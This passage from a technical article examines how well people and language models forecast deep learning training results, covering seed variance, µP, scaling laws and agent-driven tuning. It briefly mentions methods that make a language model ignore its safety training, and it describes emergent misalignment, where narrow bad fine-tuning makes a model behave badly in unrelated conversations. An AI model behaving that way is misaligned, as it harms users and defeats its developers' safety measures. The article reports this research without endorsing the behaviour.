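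The WideResNet gap also depends on the test set, which had only 2,500 images. If errors are independent, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points at this accuracy, and the observed standard deviation was 0.7. So the 16 models may have been about equally good, and someone who predicted that could have been right even though the scores differed.

Respondents did worst on training time. Most (77.7%) expected the time to convergence to vary by less than 10% between ordinary runs, and 84.5% expected 10% or less with fixed seeds. In the experiments, the largest gap between the slowest and fastest run was above 12% for every classifier, with or without fixed seeds. One ResNet56 run took 145% longer than another with the same seed. The experiments timed each run until its best-scoring checkpoint, which may come early or late by chance, and respondents may have had a steadier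 measure in mind.

### How far the survey can be trusted

With 901 answers, the random sampling error on the 83.8% is only about 2.4 points. The low response rate is a larger problem, since just 5.4% of the people contacted replied. The true share of unaware practitioners was higher if people who knew about the variation were more interested in the survey, or lower if busy experts ignored the email. Pham and colleagues add that some respondents may have hidden their ignorance.

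The survey's wording may also have confused respondents. It defined a deterministic system as one with "identical accuracy or similar running time" between identical runs, so someone who expected similar running times could reasonably have called training deterministic. Some training setups do repeat exactly, as Thomas found with a small language model, so some respondents may have described their own setups correctly.

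The survey is also almost seven years old, so the 83.8% isn't a reliable estimate of how many practitioners today don't know that fixed seeds may not be enough. It is still good evidence that many people who wrote deep learning code in 2020 didn't know this. Until 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the more basic mistake of assuming that their recipe would score the same if they ran it twice.

### What experience teaches

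Respondents averaged three years of experience with deep learning, but the more experienced ones were no more likely to know about the variation. The correlation between experience and knowing about it was 0.03, with a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.10, so any linear relationship among the respondents was weak at best.

A likely reason is that people can train models for years without running an experiment that would teach them this. Someone who changes a setting before every run can attribute every change in the score to the setting. Pham and colleagues checked 225 conference papers that trained and evaluated networks, and only 19.5% used several identical runs.

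Experience seems to help with tuning. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people two hours to find good hyperparameters for the same image classifier. Participants with more experience reached higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.60) in fewer attempts.

These findings are compatible, partly because the two groups had very different levels of experience. Eight of the 31 participants had no experience, and everyone in the "expert" group had more than nine months. A beginner may learn a lot in the first year and much less after that.

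The tuning task also required less foresight than a forecast does. Participants saw the result of each attempt before choosing the next, so they could succeed by trial and error. Most experienced participants started with the optional settings at their defaults, while novices tended to change them immediately. Leaving a default alone requires only the lowest grade of knowledge about a hyperparameter, which is knowing that the default value works.

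### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts the harder task of predicting which of two competing methods from a published paper had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. One pair, for example, might be two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The researchers wrote a summary of each method without its results, and the experts made their predictions from these summaries.

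They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and showed them 45 pairs in total. Most had published on their assigned topic, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45, or 64.4%.

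Forty-five pairs are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the experts' accuracy runs from roughly 34% to 64%, so they could be somewhat worse than chance or clearly better. The model's interval is about 49% to 78%. Its lead of seven pairs would be significant at the 5% level only if there were at most nine pairs on which one was right and the other wrong. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 23 such pairs. The claim that the model beat the experts "by a large margin" is therefore true of these pairs but uncertain in general.

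Wen, Si and colleagues also kept only the best expert for each topic, which raised the human score to 60.0%. They call this a ceiling, but they picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guess on nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best score among them averages about 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some experts could do the task.

The experts agreed with one another somewhat. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if five people had answered by tossing coins. The experts seem to have shared some ideas about what makes a method work, but those ideas didn't help them on these pairs.

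This result does not show that experts know nothing about training. The team describes the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and its own model scored much higher on the full test set of 1,585 pairs (77%). The experts judged other people's methods from summaries, without the code or any early results. The correct answers came from the original papers, and in many of these the new method may have been tuned more than the baseline. In those cases, an expert who rightly expected the new method to be no better than a well-tuned baseline would have been marked wrong.

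The model had also been trained on thousands of pairs labeled with the answers. Before this training, GPT-4.1 was right only about 52% of the time on the full set. A follow-up by Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar benefit. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after fine-tuning on past comparisons, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without this fine-tuning. People might also improve with such training, but the experts received none.

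### Newer forecasts by people

More recent data on human forecasts come mostly from neighboring fields. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something, such as a web page, to different users and measures which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests predicted the outcomes of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Their high-confidence answers were hardly more accurate, at 49.3%.

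In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted the outcomes of experiments with about 20% accuracy, and language models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right, but the models were not. An expert who is usually wrong but knows which predictions to trust can still decide well which experiments to run, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for their confidence along with their answer.

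People can also misjudge AI research ideas that they have read carefully. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers' scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more after execution than those for the experts' ideas. The reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the experts', although their scores covered qualities such as novelty and excitement as well as effectiveness.

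One expert survey did concern a training result. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers who reported this effect surveyed experts before publishing and found it was highly unexpected. This is evidence of a gap in understanding, but it can't show how often experts are wrong, because researchers are more likely to run such a survey when a result has already surprised them.

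None of these studies asked practitioners to predict the effects of changes to a recipe they used every day. That would be the fairest test of whether they understand it.

### What current models can predict

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked three language models for 288 ideas for changing the solutions to eight small machine learning tasks. Half of the ideas were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, using changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. The researchers ran each idea once and had 269 left after excluding failures. Five language models saw the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

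The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. Always guessing "worse" would have been right about 57% of the time, since roughly 43% of the ideas improved the score.

Some prediction errors were large. GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger when fitting the initial output layer of a dog breed classifier, expecting this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a clear drop. The score instead rose by one standard deviation of the changes seen on that task.

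The team judged the predicted sizes by plotting the predicted changes against the actual ones and fitting a straight line. *R²*, the square of the correlation between the two, measures how closely the points follow the line. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the predictions have no linear relationship to the outcomes. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.7), and the other models had values from 0.13 to 0.41.

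R² does not detect errors that scale every prediction by the same factor. A model that always predicted half of the true change would have an R² of 1. The team therefore also reported the slope of the line relating predicted changes to actual ones, which was 0.61 for Opus 5.5. When an idea changed the score by 2 standard deviations, the model had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes.

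Even the best possible forecast tends to underestimate the largest changes, so a team could wrongly take such a shortfall as a sign of poor forecasting. Suppose every change is the sum of a foreseeable part and an equally variable unforeseeable part. The best forecast is the foreseeable part alone. It falls short of the largest changes because the two parts tend to point in the same direction in those cases. Regressing this forecast on the actual changes gives a slope of 0.5, which is also its R². In general, an ideal forecaster's slope equals its R².

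Dividing Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 by its slope of 0.61 gives the slope of the line that estimates the actual change from the predicted one. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change was about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models. A team that uses these predictions to plan experiments should therefore scale them down, even though the models underestimated the changes that turned out to be large.

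Because each idea ran only once, nobody knows how much of the remaining error was due to chance. Results also varied by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on sorting toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. All the runs took less than 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to training large language models.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested models on 682 real training runs, including language model pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the models the settings, the code and the first fifth of each run's curve, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions against a guess that the curve would stay at the last value shown. A skill score of 0 means the prediction was no better than that guess, and 1 means it was perfect.

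On loss curves in pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a skill score of 0.66. But a curve-fitting program with no information about the recipe reached 0.62, so most of this skill doesn't require understanding the recipe. On reward curves in reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

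A smaller experiment tested knowledge of the recipe more directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues trained a set of runs in which a change to the code took effect only after the part of the curve given to the models making the predictions. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time of the prediction would have been right for 46% of the pairs. The pairs all came from one set of related runs, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent tests, but the models could clearly predict which way this change would move the results.

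The questions put to Opus 5.5 and to human experts were too different for their scores, 82% and 48.9%, to show that models now understand training better than people do. The experts compared two published methods, whereas the model saw working code, its score and the exact change. Nobody has reported how people would do on the same 269 ideas.

### A protocol for a team's own recipe

A team can test its own knowledge with changes that it might want to make anyway:

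1. List the changes before running any of them. Include removing components that the team believes are important, and draw the final set at random from the list.
2. Have each person separately write down the direction of each effect, its size, and their confidence in the direction. Lock the answers before the first run.
3. Run the unchanged recipe with several seeds to measure the spread, then run each change with enough seeds to detect an effect of the size that matters.
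4. Score the predictions against a simple guess, such as "nothing will change."

The changes should be drawn at random because the choice of questions largely determines the score. Everyone knows that a learning rate a thousand times too high will ruin a run, so a test full of such questions makes any team look good. A test made up only of changes the team expects to help understates the team's knowledge, because it leaves out most of what they know about which changes would hurt.

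Locking the predictions prevents people from adjusting them later, perhaps without noticing. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a trial of a similar rule, in which PhD students had to fill in each part of a form before they began training or testing their models and could not change their answers afterward.

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), people and models designed machine learning experiments under a fixed computing budget. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points, a team needs about seven seeds per setting to detect an effect of half a point reliably. Smaller effects should be recorded as "no detectable change", and the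 predicted direction should not be marked right or wrong.

Suppose a practitioner makes these four predictions, and the team then measures the effects over enough seeds (all effects are in points of accuracy):

| Change | Predicted effect | Confidence in direction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the learning rate | −1.0 | 90% | −2.0 |
| Remove the warm-up | −1.5 | 80% | −0.5 |
| Halve the batch size | +0.5 | 60% | +1.0 |
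| Remove gradient clipping | −1.0 | 70% | +0.5 |

The practitioner got three of the four directions right. To score the sizes, the team can use

skill = 1 − (average error of the predictions) / (average error of the simple guess)

The four predictions are off by 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 points, an average of 1.0. The guess that nothing will change is off by 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points, which also averages 1.0, so the skill is zero. This practitioner knows something about the direction of the changes, but the predicted sizes are no more accurate than assuming no effect.

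The *Brier score* evaluates the stated confidence. It is the average of the squared probabilities that the person gave to the wrong direction, which here is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.7²)/4, or 0.175. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the stated confidence was somewhat informative. Most of the score comes from the one confident mistake about gradient clipping.

Four predictions are far too few to judge how well someone predicts. Someone who is right 80% of the time needs to make about 20 predictions to have a good chance of showing a statistically significant difference from coin tossing, and someone who is right 70% of the time needs nearly 50. If that many new runs would cost too much, colleagues who haven't seen the results of old runs can predict them from the settings, as the language models did with public training logs.

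How well a forecaster appears to do can also depend on which simple guess it is compared with. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They measured each error relative to the typical change between consecutive scores. Guessing the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and guessing the best score so far gave 0.561. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because results vary between runs. The models closed half of the gap between the last-score guess and this limit, but only a little over 40% of the gap between the best-score guess and the limit.

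A team should also estimate how much variation between runs limits the accuracy of predictions for its own recipe. If its predictions are already about as accurate as that variation allows, the remaining errors don't indicate poor understanding. If a simple guess is as accurate as the team's predictions, and both have much larger errors than the variation would cause, the team has a lot left to learn about its recipe.

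A team can check its forecasts of failure only over many runs. If it gives each of 50 runs a 20% chance of diverging, about 10 should diverge. If only 2 diverged, or as many as 25, that would show that the team had misjudged the risk.

Finally, the team should ask for a reason with each prediction, and include some changes for which different reasons lead to different predictions. For example, asking people to predict the effect of adding noise to batch normalization's outputs would have exposed the wrong explanation, while asking about removing batch normalization would not.

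## Predicting large runs from small ones

A practitioner can try hundreds of settings on a small model but often only one on a very large model, because each large run costs so much. They therefore have to forecast which settings will work for the large run. A successful forecast is strong evidence of counterfactual knowledge, including the hardest grade to acquire, knowing how an answer changes with model size. The experts in the forecasting studies relied mostly on judgment, whereas practitioners who plan large runs use explicit rules that other people can test.

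### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The *width* of a network is the number of units in each layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network did very badly at the learning rate that was best for the narrowest.

The shift comes from the way a unit adds up its inputs. A unit in a hidden layer computes

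y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where n is the width of the layer before it. Suppose that every input x is either 1 or −1. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and the sum is typically √n times as large as a single weight. Standard practice is to draw the starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which keeps y at around 1 for any width.

The terms of an update add up instead of cancelling in this way. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so a step on one example changes every weight in the direction that pushes y the same way. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, makes each weight's step about as large as the learning rate η, so the n changes together move y by about n × η.

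With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, y moves by about 0.256 per step. If the width doubles to 512, y moves by 0.512, so a learning rate that was right at the smaller width is now too high. Halving it to 0.0005 brings the change back to 0.256.

Halving the learning rate for the whole network would also make the embeddings learn half as fast. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model looks up for each token. The lookup doesn't add anything up across the width, so at the original learning rate, a step changes each number by about 0.001 in both networks. In a very wide network, cutting the learning rate in proportion to the width would mean the embeddings hardly learned at all.

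*Maximal update parametrization*, or µP, therefore has a separate rule for each kind of layer. (It is the method that Wortsman and colleagues call µParam.) This is what happens under Adam when the width doubles:

| Setting | Standard practice | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of embeddings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Learning rate of hidden and output weights | unchanged | halved |
| Starting variance of hidden weights | halved | halved |
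| Starting variance of output weights | halved | quartered |
| Divisor for attention logits | multiplied by √2 | doubled |

The last row assumes that the two lists of numbers behind each attention logit also double in length. The network multiplies these lists term by term and adds up the products. The lists are unrelated at the start of training but become correlated, so the sum eventually grows in proportion to their length rather than to its square root.

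With the µP rules, a practitioner can tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one. When Yang and colleagues retrained their image classifiers with µP, the same learning rate was best at widths of 128 and 8,192.

### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

The paper's most careful test of µP used a fairly small German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using the same amount of compute: trying 5 random settings on the full model, or trying 64 on a version a quarter as wide and copying the best one to the full model. They repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with copying and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference was larger for unlucky searches. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or lower, compared with 35.27 or lower for copying.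 When they copied settings from the narrow model without µP, training diverged.

They then applied the method to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, which made it 168 times smaller. The team trained it with random settings 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of these 467 runs diverged.

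The paper puts the cost of this search at 7% of the cost of training the large model. The compute for a run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the share is

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when the team retrained GPT-3 with its original settings. On most benchmarks it did about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

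It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from better hyperparameters. Compared with the retrained baseline, the new model used a more precise number format, a different schedule for lowering the learning rate and, by mistake, a different method of encoding token positions. Each result also comes from a single run.

The large run didn't go entirely as predicted either. Training often diverged at first, and the team traced this to numbers that became zero because they were too small for the 16-bit format. Switching to 32 bits solved the problem. The team never tried other learning rates on the large model, so the experiment shows that the copied settings were good, but not that they were the best.

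According to Yang and colleagues, the method is useful only if the small model is wide enough that its best settings match those of the large one, yet narrow enough that the large one still performs much better, since otherwise nobody would need it. They write that it is unclear in theory why such a width should exist.

### µP and weight decay

Practitioners can use µP successfully while being wrong about why it works. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual explanation on language models with up to a billion parameters.

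In the example with inputs of 1 and −1, the unit's output is about √n times the size of a weight, but an update changes the output by n times the size of a step. A step that changes the weights by 1% therefore changes the output by √n percent. Kosson and colleagues call this factor of √n the *alignment ratio*. The rules of µP assume that the ratio keeps growing with width throughout training.

When the team measured the ratio during training, it soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. The team attributes this partly to batch size. A step based on a single example lines up perfectly with that example's inputs, but a step based on a large batch can't line up with the inputs of every example in it. Once the ratio is the same at every width, wide and narrow networks need the same percentage change in their weights, so µP is wrong to keep prescribing a smaller change for the wide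 network.

Weight decay can correct this mistake. In AdamW's default code, it shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step (λ is the weight decay setting), while gradient steps make them grow, and eventually the two effects balance. The weights then have a size proportional to √(η/λ). Since each step is proportional to η, the relative change per step is

relative change ∝ η / √(η/λ) = √(ηλ)

When the width doubles, µP halves η. With the default code, the relative change falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%. In Loshchilov and Hutter's recommended version, the product ηλ and the relative change both stay the same, so weight decay eventually cancels the reduction that µP prescribes.

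Learning rates transferred well only with the recommended version, though under the usual explanation the default code should transfer better, because it preserves µP's smaller updates throughout training. Several earlier groups, including Wortsman and colleagues, had found that µP worked better with the recommended version, so practitioners knew the remedy before anyone pointed out that it contradicted the theory.

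Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mainly acts as an additional warm-up, because its lower learning rate in wide networks matters only early in training. They reproduced most of its benefit with longer or stronger warm-up schedules. µP is still just as useful to someone who follows a recipe known to work, but a practitioner who understands the role of weight decay can predict that changing one line of optimizer code will break the transfer.

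### Rules fitted to small runs

Many teams rely less on theory and instead fit formulas to the settings that work best for small models. The formulas are usually power laws, in which the best batch size, for example, is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to a fixed power.

Researchers largely agree that the best batch size depends on the amount of training data. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that data is the main factor, and *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best batch size does not depend on model size. *Power Lines* also found that the best weight decay follows from the number of tokens per parameter, so practitioners can calculate it before a large run.

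*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open language models, reports that the best batch size grew with the amount of data raised to the power 0.46, so ten times as much data called for batches about 2.9 times as large. This rule accounted for 93.6% of the variance in the best batch sizes, while the rule for learning rates accounted for 79.2%.

The researchers then used both rules to predict the best settings for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. The predictions were off by an average of 22% for batch size and 37% for learning rate. Practitioners often search learning rates in steps of a factor of two or more, so a rule with a 37% error is still a good starting point. That error may be too large for a close comparison between optimizers, since Wen and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate erased one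 optimizer's lead over another.

Researchers agree less about the learning rate. *Predictable Scale* reports that the best value depends on both model size and data. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, it depended strongly on model size and only weakly on data. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that, in runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps on a small mixture-of-experts model, longer runs needed a lower peak learning rate even with µP. The paper proposes a cube-root rule, by which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

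If the cube-root rule applied to the GPT-3 experiment, the best learning rate for 300 billion tokens would have been about 2.7 times lower than for the 16 billion used in the longer searches. Yang and colleagues found that searches with 4 and 16 billion tokens gave similar results, and assumed that the settings would also suit the full run. Nobody tested that assumption at full length. The rule comes from a different type of model, so it doesn't prove that the learning rate they chose was too high.

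For mixture-of-experts models, "model size" can mean either the number of parameters active for each token or the total number. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (*Slicing and Dicing*, 2026) found that the best learning rate depended on both numbers, as well as on other settings. They decided that tuning it for every design would take too much compute, so they used a single value close to the best for their larger models.

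A poor scaling rule can also mislead researchers about other parts of the training recipe, for example by making an optimizer's advantage seem to shrink in larger models. It can also make small models look worse than they are, which is partly how the field ended up with two conflicting laws about how large a model should be.

### Two scaling laws that disagreed

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute C, a team can therefore train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. A *scaling law* for this choice predicts the best model size as

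best N ∝ C^a

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.88. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the exponent was 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's law implies a model about 58 times as large, trained on 1.7 times as much data, while Hoffmann's implies 10 times as much of each. Kaplan's law had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. To test their own prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute.

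Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by not adjusting the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one possible mistake after another. These are the exponents they found on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

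| Recipe | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.835 |
| Also counting the final layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size instead, with no decline | 0.497 |

Kaplan's team did not count the computation in the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every possible token. This layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

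The warm-up also distorted the result. It lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, which was longer than some small models should ideally have trained in total, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. This made the best amount of data appear too large at small budgets. It therefore appeared to grow more slowly as budgets increased, and the best model size appeared to grow faster. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

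Correcting the mismatched decline in learning rate, as Hoffmann's team had proposed, closed less than a third of the remaining gap. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and another AdamW setting for each model size closed all of it, even though the learning rate never declined during training. So the mismatched decline was not the main cause of the disagreement. However, lowering the learning rate toward the end of training did substantially reduce the loss.

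The final layer accounts for 38% of the total drop in the exponent, from 0.835 to 0.497, and the warm-up and the tuning account for 31% each. These shares might have been different if the team had made the corrections in another order, as with PPO's lead over TRPO. The result was similar on a second collection of text, OpenWebText2, where the exponent fell from 0.864 to 0.518.

In the reproduction of Kaplan's law, the power law fitted the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), and the 95% interval for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in fitting these runs, so a narrow one doesn't rule out bias from a recipe that suits large models better than small ones. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the warm-up and tuning reduced the loss considerably for small budgets but only slightly for large ones. The original recipe had therefore raised the loss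 mainly in the small runs, which skewed the slope of the fitted line.

Such a tilt has large consequences because teams extrapolate so far. Chinchilla used about 23,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in these experiments. If two fits recommended the same model size at that largest budget, exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 would give sizes that differ by a factor of about 30 at Chinchilla's budget.

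Hoffmann's team had a better rule than Kaplan's for choosing model size, but apparently the wrong explanation for why Kaplan's rule failed. The rule was enough for a team choosing a model size in 2022, but a team fitting its own scaling law also needed the right explanation. Without it, the team could have matched the learning rate decay to the length of every run and still repeated most of Kaplan's error.

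### Runs too expensive to repeat

Some problems appear only in the large run. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes about 20 spikes in the loss. They came at irregular intervals, sometimes late in training, and had not occurred in the smaller versions. After each spike, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

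To check whether the skipped data was at fault, the team trained on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint. No spike occurred, so the spikes seemed to require a particular combination of data and weights. The team knew how to get past a spike but couldn't predict when the next one would come, and looking for a more principled solution at that scale was too expensive.

Other teams have found the cause of a problem as well as a remedy. In a 2025 account of training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, Hugging Face describes an error it discovered after about a trillion tokens. The model was doing worse on benchmarks than the team expected from its smaller predecessor's results at the same stage. To fit the model in memory, the team had split its layers across several processors. Every processor had used the same random seed, so the pieces of each layer started with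 related weights instead of independent ones. The team corrected the seeds and restarted training.

The loss curve had looked normal, so the team noticed the error only because it could compare the results with a forecast. Comparing two small runs might not have exposed the error if both contained it.

In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, Moonshot describes first training a smaller model with a version of Muon and seeing its attention logits grow past 1,000. Wortsman and colleagues had linked such growth to divergence in small models. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a logit exceeds a limit, then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. It did not train the full model without the rule, so nobody knows how many spikes the rule prevented. But the team had identified a measurable cause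 and could watch it during the run, which the PaLM team could not do.

### Checking seeds on a few runs

Teams that can't repeat every run sometimes repeat one or two and assume that the rest vary equally little. Li and colleagues did this in a mixture-of-experts study that involved more than 2,000 runs. They trained one ordinary model and one mixture-of-experts model, both with 50 million active parameters, using five seeds for each. The average language modeling loss had a standard deviation of 0.02 for both designs. They concluded that single runs were enough for the other experiments, which included models with up to 300 million active and 6.6 billion total parameters.

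Whether 0.02 is small depends on the comparison. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.028, so two equally good designs could easily differ by 0.055. That is about 1% of the loss in these runs, which could correspond to 20% of the compute by the rough conversion from the optimizer research. The main conclusions are much more reliable than a single comparison between two similar designs would be, because they rest on trends across many runs.

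The loss on practical tasks varied far more, with an average standard deviation of 0.24 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the mixture-of-experts model. The ordinary model's standard deviation reached 0.43 on social science questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge this variation and base their main conclusions on the language modeling loss.

The seed check also may not represent the main experiments very well. Its mixture-of-experts model did worse than the ordinary one, with a loss of 5.70 compared with 5.38, whereas in the main experiments even poorly chosen mixture-of-experts designs often beat ordinary models of this size.

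Five small runs can also miss occasional failures like the two outliers among the largest PolyPythias models, and such failures may be more common in larger models.

The researchers behind *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* checked seeds on a much larger model. They studied whether language models learn better if they first train for 500 steps on artificial sequences of nested brackets. Their experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so they repeated only one configuration, the one that mattered most for their conclusions. These are the effects of the bracket training with three seeds:

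| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Reading comprehension test RACE (points) | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Loss when a word list is repeated (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The researchers had chosen this configuration partly because it showed the largest average benchmark gain at that size, so the first result could have been lucky, but two new seeds gave nearly the same gain. But the effects on grammar, reading comprehension and repeated word lists changed sign between seeds.

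The result less clearly justifies single runs on other data. The team also measured how much the benchmark gain varied between checkpoints of the same run. The standard deviation was 0.54 points for the configuration the team repeated, but 1.21 points for a model of the same size trained on a different mixture of data. Seeds may also matter more with that mixture.

Checkpoints did help show which measures needed more caution. For 12 combinations of model size and data, the team compared the effect at the final checkpoint with the average effect over the second half of training. The effect on the benchmark never changed sign, but the effect on the grammar test did in 6 combinations. This check takes little extra work because the team has already trained the models.

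The evidence that bracket training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it helps. Earlier researchers thought it prepared a model for the grammar of natural language. The inconsistent grammar scores count against this, and the team suggests instead that the model gets better at retrieving information from much earlier in a text. The average loss on repeated word lists fell in all 12 combinations, which supports this suggestion.

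Yet with the second seed, benchmark scores improved by 1.9 points while the loss on repeated lists got slightly worse. On one mixture of data, the 3-billion-parameter model got better at repeating lists but gained nothing on the benchmarks. Better retrieval may be only part of the explanation, or the word lists may be a poor measure of retrieval. A more direct test would keep the bracket training but block the improvement in retrieval, much as Santurkar and colleagues kept batch normalization but brought back the shifting inputs.

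## Judging recipes found by AI agents

A practitioner who tunes a recipe by hand usually expects a particular effect from each change and learns from the result. When an AI agent does the tuning, the practitioner may see only the finished recipe. An agent can also run hundreds of experiments in a few days, which makes it more likely that a chance result will be mistaken for progress. Someone judging such a recipe has to ask whether the improvement is real and whether people now understand training better.

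### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a program in which an AI coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its validation loss. If the loss improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it undoes the edit and tries something else. Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent can't change the data preparation or the evaluation, and that it reads the experiment history before planning the next experiment. It runs about 12 experiments an hour.

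Karpathy had an AI agent look for improvements to nanochat, his code for training small language models, which he had already tuned by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy then applied the changes to one with 24 layers. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a file in his repository, the changes cut the time needed to train the larger model to match OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a combination of 22 tests called CORE from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11%.

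Some of the changes seem to have corrected oversights. Blockchain News, relaying Karpathy's account, reports that the code normalized the queries and keys used to compute attention scores but had no multiplier to sharpen the scores afterwards, so the agent added one. The agent also corrected AdamW settings and adjusted the weight decay and the starting weights.

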